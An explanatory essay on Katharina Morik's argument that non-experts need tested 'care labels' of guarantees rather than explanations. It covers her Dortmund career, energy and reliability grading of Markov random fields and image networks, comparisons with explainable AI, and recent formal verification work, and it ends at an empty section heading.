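# Katharina Morik's views on trustworthy machine learning, guarantees and explainability

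## Who is Katharina Morik, and what does she mean by trustworthy machine learning?

Katharina Morik (born 1956) is a German computer scientist who spent more than three decades at TU Dortmund University. She works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its rules or predictions from data instead of getting them from a programmer. Morik thinks explanations of a program's outputs help mainly people with the training and time to study them, though many researchers hold that such explanations are enough for people to trust the program. She thinks everyone else needs a short statement, similar to what the buyer of a washing machine gets, of properties that theory has proved and tests have confirmed for the machine in question. She developed most of these ideas with co-authors in Dortmund and at Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute, and wrote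 only a few of the texts alone.

### Career

Morik received her doctorate from the University of Hamburg in 1981. The library portal EconBiz gives her thesis subject as belief systems in artificial intelligence, a topic that belonged as much to linguistics as to computing. She asked how to use theories of what speakers convey implicitly to validate programs that model a person's convictions. The thesis was already concerned with checking a program against a theory, though it would be a stretch to find her later views in it.

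Morik set up the chair of artificial intelligence at TU Dortmund in 1991 and retired in 2023, according to the Lamarr Institute's profile *Katharina Morik*. Over those years she moved from inductive logic programming, which learns rules written in formal logic, to support vector machines, which separate classes of data by the widest possible margin, and to probabilistic graphical models, which represent the probabilities of many connected variables as a graph. All three have substantial mathematical theory, which may be why she expects a method to have some.

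SFB 876, a research centre on data analysis under resource constraints, probably shaped Morik's idea of trust more than any other project. It ran from 2011 to 2022, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). The DFG's project record, *SFB 876*, lists her as spokesperson and as joint head of four of its research projects. The centre brought together specialists in machine learning and in embedded systems, the small computers inside cars, sensors and machines. Running time was already a standard concern in data analysis. The centre added memory, energy and communication, and studied them both on small devices and in particle physics, where the volume of data strains even large computing facilities.

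From 2018 to 2022 Morik was also spokesperson of ML2R, a publicly backed competence centre for machine learning in the Rhine-Ruhr region. ML2R's page on trustworthy learning lists the lack of theoretical guarantees among the shortcomings of modern methods, along with poor robustness and interpretability. ML2R became the Lamarr Institute, with Morik as founding director. Transport Journal, a trade publication, described her as one of four co-directors, and the institute now lists her among its directors emeritus.

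### Method, model, implementation and guarantee

Her position depends on keeping apart four things that everyday talk about "the AI" runs together. A spam filter will do as an example.

The *method* is the general procedure, before anyone has collected data or written code. In *Yes we care!* (2022), Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues define it as a combination of components for performing a learning task. If the filter's builder chooses decision trees, the procedure looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates spam from ordinary mail in a set of examples, such as whether the message contains the word "prize". It then splits the examples by the answer and repeats both steps on each part until it reaches a depth the builder has set.

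The *model* is the tree this procedure produces from particular data, such as one firm's mail from last year. The *implementation* is the program that carries out the method on particular hardware, such as an employee's phone. A *guarantee* is a property of the method that someone has proved under stated assumptions. For example, if the builder limits a decision tree's depth to twenty, classifying a message never takes more than twenty questions, whatever the data.

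That guarantee is true, but the employee learns rather little from it. A tree trained on last year's mail may stay within twenty questions and still miss this year's frauds. If it catches nearly all the spam at one firm, that result applies to this tree and that firm's mail, not to decision trees in general. The guarantee also doesn't cover the code on the phone. Badly written code could reload the whole tree from storage before every question, or a bug could send messages down the wrong branch.

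The same gap appears in running time. Theory usually gives only the rate at which running time grows with the size of the input. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Care Label Concept* that a program can keep to that rate and still be slow because of large constant factors. It can also miss the rate because of overhead or a mistake in the implementation.

Morik and Chen (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the results of SFB 876, note that "model" can mean either a whole class of possible learning results or one particular result. The spam filter's tree is a model in the second sense. The same chapter illustrates how much the implementation matters. Researchers took learned decision trees with an average of 1,349 nodes and wrote two programs to apply them. One ran the classification algorithm as it stood, and the other unfolded the tree into a long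 series of if-else statements. They ran both on an ARM processor and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured for a given task, and measured the energy used per item classified.

| Energy per item, in nanojoules | Tree as it stands | Tree unfolded into if-else statements |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA | 6.84 | 45.95 |
| ARM processor | 105.5 | 52.76 |

Unfolding the tree halves energy use on the ARM processor but increases it almost sevenfold on the FPGA. Which program uses less energy depends on the chip, so a claim that decision trees in general save energy would mean very little.

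### The argument of 2021

Morik argues for building trust on such properties in *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a chapter she wrote with Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum, Michael Fisher, Fosca Giannotti, Stuart Russell and Karen Yeung. The seven divided the chapter among themselves and credit its third section, on the difficulty of understanding, to Morik alone.

She starts from H. L. Mencken's quip that every human problem has an easy solution which is neat, plausible and wrong. She argues that AI systems are hard to understand both because they are complicated and because people like simple explanations that fit what they already know.

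She starts with the system, using search advertising as an example. Someone who types a query into a search engine sees a few advertisements beside the results. Companies bid for that space in an auction, after working out which of their client brands has the best chance of winning. The brands have adapted their websites to improve their odds. At least four systems are involved, and each uses machine learning. If the user asks why a particular advertisement appeared, an honest short answer might be that similar users clicked on it. But the user will take "similar" to mean shared interests or personality, whereas the system may be computing the angle between two lists of a thousand weighted numbers. If it sorts users into groups with a clustering algorithm, the search is heuristic, and the same algorithm may group the same people differently on the next run.

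A user who has mastered the mathematics still does not know what the machine is executing, because software now selects and tunes many steps of an analysis automatically and adapts algorithms to the hardware. Graphical models can be calculated approximately with several families of methods, and each implementation has its own error bounds and its own memory, energy and time requirements. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple computing units, allow an almost unlimited number of designs. Developers find good ones by trial and error, and these do not always have theoretical bounds on error or resource use.

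Morik notes that understanding the principles of these systems takes statistics and some knowledge of optimisation. She thinks people are born with the capacity to learn this, but not everyone has learned it. Putting the mathematics into words doesn't easily solve the problem, because people also find verbal expressions of quantity hard to interpret.

Morik asks what kind of understanding each person needs. A developer needs an accurate picture of how the system works, which takes years of training. A scientist may want to prove when it fails. A smartphone owner needs to know how to use the phone and roughly what it will do. People trusted their smartphones right away without knowing how they worked. Designers can help users with a good metaphor, as long as it doesn't mislead them. Morik warns in particular that users tend to attribute intentions to a system, when only its developers and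 producers have any.

Finally, she proposes that understanding a system can also mean knowing its properties and what they mean for one's own purpose. A "care label" like the ones in clothes could list these properties for an implemented algorithm on a certain computing platform, including bounds on error, running time, memory and energy, as well as fairness and robustness. People could read the label without any training or interest in AI. Scientists would have to devise tests that verify each label for each implementation, and in trying to do so they would learn where research is still missing.

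The smartphone example gives this argument limited support. It shows that people trust things they do not understand, but they trust unsafe products too. Only the tested guarantee behind the label could justify that trust. By Morik's own account, theory often cannot provide such a guarantee for deep networks, which are among the systems people find hardest to understand. Her proposal looks much better for methods such as graphical models, where there are proofs to draw on.

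Among Morik's co-authors, Yeung bases trustworthiness on human rights, backed by law and an independent regulator. Fisher bases it on formal verification of how an autonomous system makes its decisions, and is the closest to Morik because both want proof. Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want, because a capable system with the wrong objective does more damage than a weak one. Morik's guarantees would not satisfy Russell or Yeung on their own, because a program can be exact and fast and use few resources, yet still pursue the wrong goal or violate someone's rights.

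### Why energy, memory and time belong on the list

Resource use can seem out of place beside fairness and robustness. Chatila's section of the same chapter lists the classical attributes of a dependable computer system, which include availability, safety and security but not energy use. Few people would call a car untrustworthy because it burns a lot of petrol.

But resources determine whether the devices that SFB 876 studied work at all. Morik and Marwedel (2023), in the *Preface* to the same book, observe that results which arrive too late may be useless, and conclude that systems which interact with the physical world need real-time guarantees. A collision warning that comes a second late, for example, is practically as bad as a wrong one. Memory can be just as limiting. Morik and colleagues note that an Arduino, a cheap microcontroller board, may have only 256 kilobytes of it, which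 limits how many parameters (learned numbers) a model can have. Large machines run out of memory too. Morik and Chen cite an analysis of 4,960 failed deep-learning runs, 8.8% of which failed because the graphics processor ran out of memory. Energy determines how long a sensor with no connection to the grid can keep running.

Shrinking a model to save resources, by removing parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely, can also make it less accurate. Morik and Marwedel therefore want a theoretical account of the trade-off between lower energy consumption and a higher error rate, in both training and using a model. A customer told only that a new version doubles battery life does not know whether it makes more errors.

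A regulator needs some figures that a user can ignore, such as the electricity used to train a model, which the user doesn't pay for. Morik and colleagues compared image-recognition networks, including ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Large. MobileNetV3-Large is clearly the better choice for a phone's owner. It uses 0.45 billion arithmetic operations where ResNet-18 uses 3.64 billion, has fewer than half the parameters, and is right more often on its first guess (74% against about 70%). But training it took an estimated 35.13 kilowatt-hours, against 6.55 for ResNet-18, because it needed 600 passes through the training data rather than 90. The team extrapolated both estimates from power and time measured over ten passes, but a fivefold gap leaves room for some error.

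Somebody acting for the public might want to. In *Yes we care!*, Morik and colleagues argue that climate goals call for rules on the energy consumption of machine learning, and that the agencies which write such rules need valid information. Their example is BERT, a language model whose training used about one megawatt-hour, as much as a one-person household uses in eight months. Morik and Chen give the usual way to turn such figures into emissions. One first estimates the electricity from the training time, the number of processors, their average power and the efficiency of the computing centre, and then calculates

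tonnes of CO₂ equivalent = kilowatt-hours × kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour ÷ 1,000.

For GPT-3, a much larger language model than BERT, they report 1,287 megawatt-hours over 14.8 days and 552.1 tonnes, or about 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Electricity half as carbon-intensive would have halved the footprint, so the agency has to know where the training took place as well as what hardware it used.

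The objection about the car is right that high consumption does not make a system untrustworthy, but people plan around the stated figure and need it to be correct. More recently, in *Resource-Aware Machine Learning*, Morik (2025) argues that computing now has such an environmental impact that people should choose an implemented model by how little it consumes, and that its resource use therefore has to be measurable, tested and easy to compare. This rule makes sense only for choosing among models that already do the job well enough, because a model that does nothing would consume the least. The user therefore needs error bounds as well as energy figures.

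## When does Morik think people need to understand a model?

Morik thinks people need to understand a model when they build it, correct it or use it in their own field of expertise. In the late 1980s and early 1990s she worked on programs for these people. She called her approach "sloppy modelling" because an expert could start with a rough, partly wrong model of a subject as long as the program helped revise every decision later.

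### Building a model together

In *Balanced Cooperative Modeling* (1994), Morik describes MOBAL, a program that stores facts and rules about a subject in formal logic. The user can type in a rule, or one of MOBAL's learning tools can search for rules that fit the facts stored so far. Morik contrasts this with an approach where the user prepares examples, runs an algorithm and takes the result, and with one where the program leads and prompts the user for each piece of information. She wanted users to guide the learning and stay in control, with the option of leaving any task to the program.

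Her running example is German traffic law. One rule makes a car's owner responsible for any event involving the car. Suppose MOBAL applies this rule to a serious accident and derives that Luc is responsible because his Renault was involved. The expert knows this is wrong. Morik recommends that the expert enter the negation of the conclusion rather than delete it, so that MOBAL contains both the claim and its denial. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. MOBAL avoids this by setting the contradictory statements aside and reasoning with the rest. It also draws the chain of inferences that led to the contradiction, which helps the expert find the faulty rule.

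She can then list Luc's accident as an exception. If exceptions accumulate, a learning tool compares the cases where the rule worked with those where it failed, and tries to find a concept that separates them, in this case "minor violation". In Germany a car's owner has to pay the fine for a minor violation even if somebody else was driving, so the corrected rule covers only minor violations. The denial stays in place, and MOBAL can't learn a new rule that would again imply that Luc is responsible for the accident.

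The expert understands this model in a strong sense, because she reads and changes the same rule that the program applies. But understanding a model this way takes work even when the model is small. For a model of jaundice, a collaborator supplied facts and rules, and the rule base grew to about 200 rules. The graph of their dependencies had 127 nodes, which another of MOBAL's tools condensed to 50 to give an overview. Morik reports that new users had trouble choosing among the program's many options, and that setting the criteria for accepting a rule seemed to take experience. She had only preliminary studies outside traffic law and jaundice, so the paper shows that such cooperation is possible but not how well it usually works.

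Almost three decades later, Morik and colleagues write in *Yes we care!* that this close interaction gives developers and users a common understanding but does not scale to larger groups of affected people. In the traffic example, one expert can spend a week on the rules, but the thousands of car owners who pay the fines will never work with the system.

### Experts and customers

Morik and colleagues begin their 2022 argument by saying that explainable AI, meaning techniques that help people understand a model or its individual outputs, is of significant importance to experts and developers. Some companies, for example, employ staff who know machine learning well and need to inspect a learned model. A physicist or drug developer may also work with a machine-learning specialist to set up a reliable analysis.

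In *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025), a German white paper on comprehensible AI, Samek and Schmid cite an example from antibiotics research. A model estimated how well molecules act against bacteria and predicted which part of each molecule was probably responsible. A chemist can turn such a prediction into a hypothesis and test it in the laboratory.

Most people affected by machine learning, however, never meet the system or its developers. Patients take for granted that somebody has properly approved a drug or a diagnostic method. An online shopper relies on a vendor, a shop, a recommendation engine and a company that optimises clicks, and trusts that they all work properly. Morik and colleagues call such people "customers" of machine learning and assume that they don't want to spend time studying a model.

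These customers still want the product to meet certain requirements. Theoretical results cover part of what they need to know, but these are scattered across decades of publications and take years of study to find and understand. The team remarks that customers who won't study one model will be even less interested in taking courses. Experts should therefore gather the results, check them against the actual program and publish them in a form that requires no knowledge of the field. The team considers this closer to certification than to explanation, and people already rely on a similar arrangement when they buy a washing machine.

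The assumption about customers is the weakest part of this argument, because people's interest in a model depends on what is at stake for them. Samek and Schmid imagine an average citizen, Tobias, who has used a translation program and experimented with ChatGPT without caring much how either reaches its results. When a bank refuses him a loan because its AI system rates his risk of default as too high, he wants to know exactly how this came about. He was a customer in Morik's sense until the refusal, so her distinction probably works better between situations than between kinds of people.

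Morik and colleagues present their proposal as filling a gap that explainable AI leaves open, and it doesn't require anyone to give up explanations. ML2R, the competence centre for which Morik was spokesperson, worked on both approaches. One group there studied how to build structured knowledge into models to get meaningful explanations. Another summarised the properties and guarantees of whole families of models for non-experts. The centre also developed tools that let people supervise a learning system, a purpose similar to MOBAL's.

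### Models that look easy to read

By 2022, Morik and her colleagues had several doubts about whether using only models that anybody can read, such as logical rules or decision trees, would avoid the problem. Morik comes from this tradition herself, since her early field, inductive logic programming, assumed that people find relational logic easy to understand.

A small decision tree is easy to follow, but very deep ones quickly become too complex to grasp intuitively. Morik and Chen count roughly 675 paths from the first question to an answer in the trees from the energy experiment with the two processors. A person could trace a single item through such a tree but could hardly say what the tree does in general.

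Redundant features, which carry nearly the same information, cause a less obvious problem. Morik and colleagues point out that decision trees do not weight such features appropriately, whereas support vector machines do. Suppose that the words "prize" and "winner" almost always occur together in a spam filter's training data. If the tree splits on "prize" first, "winner" then adds almost no information, so the tree may never use it. A reader would conclude that "winner" has nothing to do with spam, although the tree might have used it instead of "prize" if a few messages had been different. This seems worse to me than the problem of size, because someone who faces 675 paths at least knows that they haven't understood the tree.

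Numbers are hard to interpret even in a small tree, and Morik and colleagues repeat her 2021 point that putting them into words doesn't solve this. If a program translates a probability into "likely", one reader may think of 60% and another of 90%.

Samek and Schmid, who are much more optimistic about explanation, agree that decision trees and regressions with many variables are often hard to interpret. They recommend explanation methods for these supposedly transparent models too. That would help an analyst with the spam filter, but it would give the employee who only wants to read their mail more to study.

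### The refused loan and the horse pictures

Suppose the bank sends Tobias a certificate for its method instead of an explanation. He learns that the method calculates probabilities exactly and that the program passed its tests. Both facts are true for every applicant, so he can't learn from them why the bank turned him down. He can't even rule out a mistake in his case, since an exact calculation from the wrong income still gives the wrong result.

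In Samek and Schmid's story, the bank gives Tobias a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the system to approve the loan. He can then see which factors were decisive, check whether the bank had the right data about him, and work on the factors he can change. European data-protection law also entitles him to an explanation of how the system reached its result, and no guarantee about a method can replace such explanations.

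The advice may still be poor. Samek and Schmid note that explanation methods, like the models themselves, often rely on correlations rather than causes. If a model has learned that people with savings accounts default less often, Tobias could open one and get his loan without being any better able to repay it.

Wojciech Samek, who heads a research group on explainable AI at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, makes a broader case for explanation in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a guest article for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. He disputes the common argument that good testing should be enough for AI, as it is for medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. For years, he says, researchers judged models by performance scores alone. When they developed methods of explanation, they discovered that some models with good scores relied on irrelevant cues. One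 model recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that many of them carried.

Layer-wise relevance propagation can expose such a trick. It works backwards from the network's prediction, giving each neuron a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution, until every pixel has a score. If the highest scores lie on the watermark rather than the horse, the developer knows that something is wrong.

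Guarantees about the method would not have revealed this. The network could have stayed within every limit on time, memory and energy and still scored well on test pictures with the same watermark. The fault was in what one model had learned from one set of data. Morik's patients, who rely on an approval procedure, are in much the same position as the people taking medicine in Samek's example, so the horse pictures are strong evidence against replacing inspection with guarantees.

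They count much less against her division of labour. The person who finds the watermark is a developer or an auditor, and an ordinary user has no reason to look at pixel scores. Samek and Schmid themselves say that explanations are often unnecessary. In their example, nobody knows in detail how a guide dog recognises a zebra crossing, but people can trust that its trainers prepared it well. They also imagine a certifier, Akira, who uses explanations to examine AI systems. Morik's customers would be better off if someone like Akira inspected the model as well as checking the guarantees.

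But Akira needs explanations that are correct. Many methods don't look inside the model and instead infer what mattered from its inputs and outputs, for instance by changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. Samek and Schmid warn that the explanation may not match what the model does. Researchers therefore measure its faithfulness (how well it agrees with the model's behaviour) and its robustness (whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly).

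This is much weaker than MOBAL, where the expert saw the actual rule that the program applied. Some newer systems again let users correct a model after reading its explanations, and Samek and Schmid cite studies in which this improved models for detecting cancer and industrial defects. But if the explanation is unfaithful, the user may "correct" an error that the model never made.

The University of Tübingen project *Theoretical guarantees for explainable machine learning* runs from October 2025 to September 2028. Its researchers observe that scientists in other fields use explanations produced after the fact to "confirm" that their models are trustworthy, although it is unclear whether and under which assumptions this works. The research plan is not evidence that such explanations fail. The researchers want to prove guarantees for feature attribution methods, which assign each input a share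 of the credit for an output. If they succeed, some explanations will come with the kind of proof that Morik asks of learning methods.

### Large language models

Morik's documented criticism of opaque models dates from 2021 and is about deep neural networks in general. Her documented remarks on language models are about the resources they use. In 2023, Morik and Chen singled out big language models such as GPT-3 for the tremendous amounts of energy they may use. In 2025, Morik wrote that large models "consume too much" and that their designers, like those of small embedded devices, have to take the hardware into account.

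Her interviews deal mainly with other subjects. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's *How important is German AI research worldwide?*, an undated interview that refers to events of 2019, she calls for long-term European investment and says that Europe could develop "people-centred AI research". *Lessons from Resource-Aware Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) covers her experience of combining machine learning with medical applications. Her remarks on energy and her call for people-centred research do not address whether chatbot users need to understand the chatbot.

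Generative models are also difficult to explain. Samek and Schmid report that many classic explanation methods no longer work on them, or reach their limits, because the models and their training data are so large. Asking a chatbot how it arrived at an answer doesn't help, since its account can be as wrong as the answer. Samek and Schmid suggest that control may matter more than explanation for these models. Specialists would find the parts of a model connected with unwanted behaviour and adjust them without retraining it. Ordinary users would then depend on other people's work, as Morik's customers do, but far fewer of the model's properties would have been proved.

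## How do care labels turn theory into guarantees that can be tested?

Morik wants customers, who rely on checks that other people carry out, to get the results on a sheet about the size of an index card. She suggested these care labels in her part of *Trustworthy AI*. *Yes we care!* (2022), a paper with nine authors, develops the suggestion and credits the idea to her. It applies the labels to Markov random fields, a type of probabilistic graphical model. The other care label paper, *The Care Label Concept* (2021), also covers neural networks.

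### From theorem to label

Morik and colleagues compare implementations of a method to brands of refrigerator, which all keep food cool but differ in noise, energy use and lowest temperature. The upper part of their label therefore describes the method and stays the same wherever the method runs, while the lower part describes one implementation on one machine.

Experts begin with the upper part by breaking the method into components. A Markov random field, for example, has a loss function, which measures how badly the model fits the data, an optimiser, which adjusts the model's numbers to reduce that loss, and an inference algorithm, which computes probabilities from the finished model. The experts record what theory has established about each component, such as whether it always gives the same output for the same input. They turn these findings into grades from A (best) to D for expressivity,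 usability, reliability, running time and memory, and store them in a database that other researchers can extend.

The whole method normally gets the worst grade among its components. If the inference algorithm earns an A for reliability but the optimiser earns a C because it may settle on a poor solution, the method gets a C. This seems fair, since exact probabilities from a badly fitted model are of little use.

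A program then tests the implementation. It runs bound checks, which compare the quality of the results, the running time and the memory use with what the theory of the method requires, and awards a tick for each check passed. It also measures how much time, memory and energy the implementation uses on that machine. A method can have a D for running time and a tick beside it, which means it slows down badly on large inputs but stays within its theoretical bound.

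To check running time, the program tries inputs of increasing size and looks for the type of curve that best fits the measurements. Morik and colleagues use straight lines, quadratic curves and exponential curves, and choose the type *f* that makes this quantity smallest:

Σ (y − f(x, θ))² + λR(θ)

Here x is the input size, y is the measured time, and θ stands for the numbers that set the curve's shape. The second term penalises some choices of θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If theory guarantees at most quadratic growth but an exponential curve fits best, something is wrong with the implementation. Passing this bound check doesn't prove that a program always stays within the bound, because it may still slow down at input sizes nobody tried.

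### Why published results are not enough

Developers could already document a particular model in text and tables, using formats such as Google's model cards and IBM's FactSheets. Morik and colleagues consider these necessary but insufficient, because nobody has checked whether the implementation has the properties that its method has in theory. They support this with a study of recommendation algorithms, which suggest products or films.

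Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 relevant papers that proposed deep-learning methods for this task. They requested missing code and data, waited 30 days for replies, and could reproduce the results of only seven papers. Six of those seven methods often performed worse than simple methods that the researchers had tuned carefully. On data from the review site Epinions, the researchers hid one item from each user's history and counted how often it appeared among a method's top five suggestions. It appeared 42% of the time for one of the neural methods and 54% of the time for a list of the most popular items, which was the same for every user. In a follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues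 (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

This is good evidence against taking published numbers on trust, but it supports care labels only indirectly. The problems were missing code and weak comparisons, and the researchers did not test any theoretical bounds. The 2022 labels also don't grade accuracy, so a recommender that is less accurate than a list of bestsellers could still get good grades.

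Morik's other reason for testing is that code can depart from theory or perform very differently on different machines, as the decision trees did on two processors. A graphics processor may draw several hundred watts to train a network, while a microcontroller could run the same type of network on less than one watt.

### Markov random fields

Imagine a grid of streets with a sensor on each that reports whether the street is free or jammed. A Markov random field joins neighbouring streets by a line and gives every possible state of the whole grid a probability:

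P(x) = (1/Z) × ∏ ψ_C(x_C)

Here x is one complete state, such as "everything jammed". C is a clique, a group of variables all directly linked to one another, which in a street grid means a pair of neighbours. For each pair, ψ is a number that is larger when the two streets' states are more compatible. The product of these numbers is the state's score. Dividing that score by Z, the sum of the scores of all possible states, gives the state's probability.

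For example, suppose that for three streets in a row, ψ is 3 if two neighbours are in the same state and 1 if they differ. If all three streets are jammed, the score is 3 × 3 = 9. The scores of all eight possible combinations add up to 32, so the probability that all three are jammed is 9/32, or about 28%.

Adding up eight scores is easy, but a 14 × 14 grid has 196 variables and about 10⁵⁹ states. The junction tree algorithm still finds exact probabilities by grouping the variables into overlapping clusters, arranging the clusters as a tree and passing partial sums along the branches. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster. On this grid, that cluster contains at least 15 variables, which have 32,768 possible combinations of values. Adding a row and a column to the grid doubles that number.

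Loopy belief propagation is an approximation that takes much less computation. The algorithm passes estimates between neighbouring variables until the numbers settle or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In a grid, however, an estimate can travel round a block and return to its starting point, where the algorithm counts it again as new evidence. The resulting probabilities are often too high or too low.

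Morik and colleagues obtained these results for the two algorithms, with the measurements taken on a 14 × 14 grid:

| | Junction tree | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A | D |
| Running time (theory) | D | B |
| Measured time | 9.86 seconds | 599.84 microseconds |
| Measured energy | 416.88 watt-seconds | 20.63 milliwatt-seconds |

Exact inference took about 16,000 times as long as the approximation and used about 20,000 times as much energy. It drew 42 watts on average against 34, so nearly all the extra energy comes from the longer running time. The labels make this choice clear even to somebody who has never heard of either algorithm. A city planning a new bridge can wait ten seconds for an answer, but a navigation service that updates its estimates every second can't. Loopy belief propagation may still do well on a particular problem, because its D means only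 that it has no general guarantee.

The bound check for reliability tests whether an implementation recovers the right probabilities. The tester builds an artificial model with known parameters and computes each variable's true probabilities with the junction tree algorithm. The implementation then has to compute the same probabilities. For each variable, the program calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

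Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the true probability of each value and q the one the implementation gave. The result is zero if they agree. The largest divergence for any variable has to stay below a threshold, and only junction tree inference passed.

Morik and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01 in their 2021 paper. If a street is jammed exactly half the time, an implementation could put the probability at 57% and still pass, which is a rather loose tolerance for a method whose advantage is that it's exact. The reference answer is a bigger problem. It comes from the junction tree algorithm, so if the tester uses the same code for the reference and for the implementation under test, a bug would cause the same error in both results. On a 4 × 4 grid, the tester could rule this out by summing over all 65,536 states directly.

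### The neural network experiment of 2021

Neural networks didn't fit this procedure. The general bounds proved for them were the same for every type of network, so they gave no reason to grade one type above another. Calculating a network's properties from the theory also took too much computation. And experts couldn't grade a network component by component, because the quality of its predictions does not follow from the properties of its layers.

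Morik and colleagues therefore graded individual trained models. They took four that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection: AlexNet, VGG11, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Large. They divided the models' results into quarters, graded A to D, separately for accuracy, arithmetic operations, number of parameters and training energy. MobileNetV3-Large got a D for training energy and an A for everything else. ResNet-18 got only Bs and Cs.

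Robustness tests replaced most of the bound checks. The team showed the models pictures damaged in various ways and sequences of frames with growing disturbances. The team also added noise that an algorithm had calculated to mislead the models. MobileNetV3-Large earned As and Bs in these tests, while ResNet-18 earned Cs and Ds.

The measurements are stronger evidence for testing implementations than the recommender study is. On an ordinary processor, MobileNetV3-Large took 28 milliseconds per picture and ResNet-18 took 31, although MobileNetV3-Large needs only an eighth of the arithmetic. It also used more memory (0.83 gigabytes against 0.65), despite being the smaller model. The team suspected that the software they used had not been adapted to the hardware.

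All four models are small and old by today's standards, and their grades are interesting now mainly because they show what happens when theory provides no grades.

### What the grades prove

With four models and four letters, each grade is a place in a ranking. On accuracy, second and third place are less than one percentage point apart, and third and fourth are more than twelve apart, yet each gap lowers the grade by one letter. In the frame sequences, MobileNetV3-Large changed its answer from one frame to the next 7% of the time and ResNet-18 8% of the time. That one-point difference put one in the upper half of the scale and the other in the lower half. A model could also drop from A to C if somebody added better models to the comparison.

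Morik and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 should not be used in safety-critical areas. They may well be right, but the ranking is not enough to establish this because it only compares the four models with one another. The least fragile model would have received an A even if all four had been dangerously fragile.

The grades for Markov random fields do not depend on competitors. Morik and colleagues had ten experts vote on them and resolved ties in the method's favor. The vote matters little for the reliability of junction tree inference, which is proven to be exact, but it matters more for usability, which can't be proven. In the 2021 paper, junction tree inference gets a B for usability because the user must know or estimate the graph, and loopy belief propagation gets a C because the user must also decide when to stop it. Another ten experts might grade them differently. Resolving ties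 in the method's favor is also an odd choice for a certificate whose readers can't check it, because they would be safer with the lower grade if half the experts have doubts.

The bound checks used synthetic data and small grids, with at most 15 × 15 variables in the 2021 paper. Synthetic data makes sense for the recovery test, since nobody knows the true probabilities for real traffic. But a real street network is larger and less regular than a grid, so the checks give little idea of how the same code would perform on one.

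The two papers also treat accuracy differently. The 2022 labels leave it out because the team wanted to describe a method independently of any data set or use, and accuracy depends on both. The 2021 labels for neural networks grade it because they describe models trained on particular data. Both decisions are reasonable, but the two kinds of label look much alike, and their intended readers don't want to study the difference between a method and a model. Someone who sees an A for reliability on a spam filter's label will probably think the filter catches spam reliably, even if the label leaves out accuracy.

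### Can anyone do this for every method?

Care labels require someone to grade every component of every method and write suitable tests, while researchers keep publishing new methods. Morik and colleagues respond that software might one day generate the tests from published proofs. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an undated outline of the Lamarr Institute's research in this area, describes turning proofs into test procedures as a future challenge.

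AI has since made it much easier to put published proofs into a form that computers can process. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, its language model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, and Claude's version has 13 million lines. Most theorems about inference algorithms are far easier, so formalizing their proofs is unlikely to be the main obstacle any more. Someone would still have to derive a useful test from each proof.

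A month later, Anthropic and its partner Theorem did the opposite and turned tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that the test programs would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks.

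For the programs it covers, such a proof is much stronger than a bound check, which tests only a limited number of inputs. A proof of the same kind that a junction tree program always returns exact probabilities would make the recovery test and its generous threshold unnecessary.

The label would still need measurements, because the proofs describe an idealised computer. They assume a single-threaded program and rely on models of the processor and Linux. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, adds that they do not cover hardware faults. The report also describes an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. The team still ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95%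 of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. Only such a test can show whether the formal description matches the Python that people actually use.

A proof can also establish very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had a language model write solutions to short programming exercises in Dafny, which has a built-in proof checker. On one set of exercises, the checker accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result should be. In another example, a program that should return the largest number in a list returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, yet passes because the specification requires only that the result not be negative. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on the blog of a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what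 to prove and under which assumptions. Morik's labels have an advantage here, because experts have to decide which property matters before anyone awards a tick.

Defining correct behavior is often the hardest part of verifying a learned model. An engineer can prove that a spam filter's code never crashes and always follows the branches of its decision tree correctly. To prove that the filter catches fraud, the engineer would need a formal definition of a fraudulent message, and with such a definition there would be little need to learn the filter from examples. The Lamarr Institute therefore expects traditional program verification to help with AI systems written as explicit code.

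Morik and colleagues cite work that calculates a "maximum safe radius", the largest change to an input that is certain not to alter a trained network's answer. This guarantee covers the model itself and not only its code, but it doesn't show that the answer was right. A network that recognises horses by a copyright watermark could also have a large safe radius.

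## How do her ideas relate to the Lamarr Institute's work and to European rules?

Morik's influence on the Lamarr Institute is easiest to document in its work on AI labels, which her co-authors have continued since she retired. Their newer labels keep the short graphic format but drop the check against theory that mattered most to her. European rules require some of the same information as her care labels, but also much that no label for a method can supply, because the requirements depend mainly on what people use an AI system for.

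### Lamarr's programme and where it comes from

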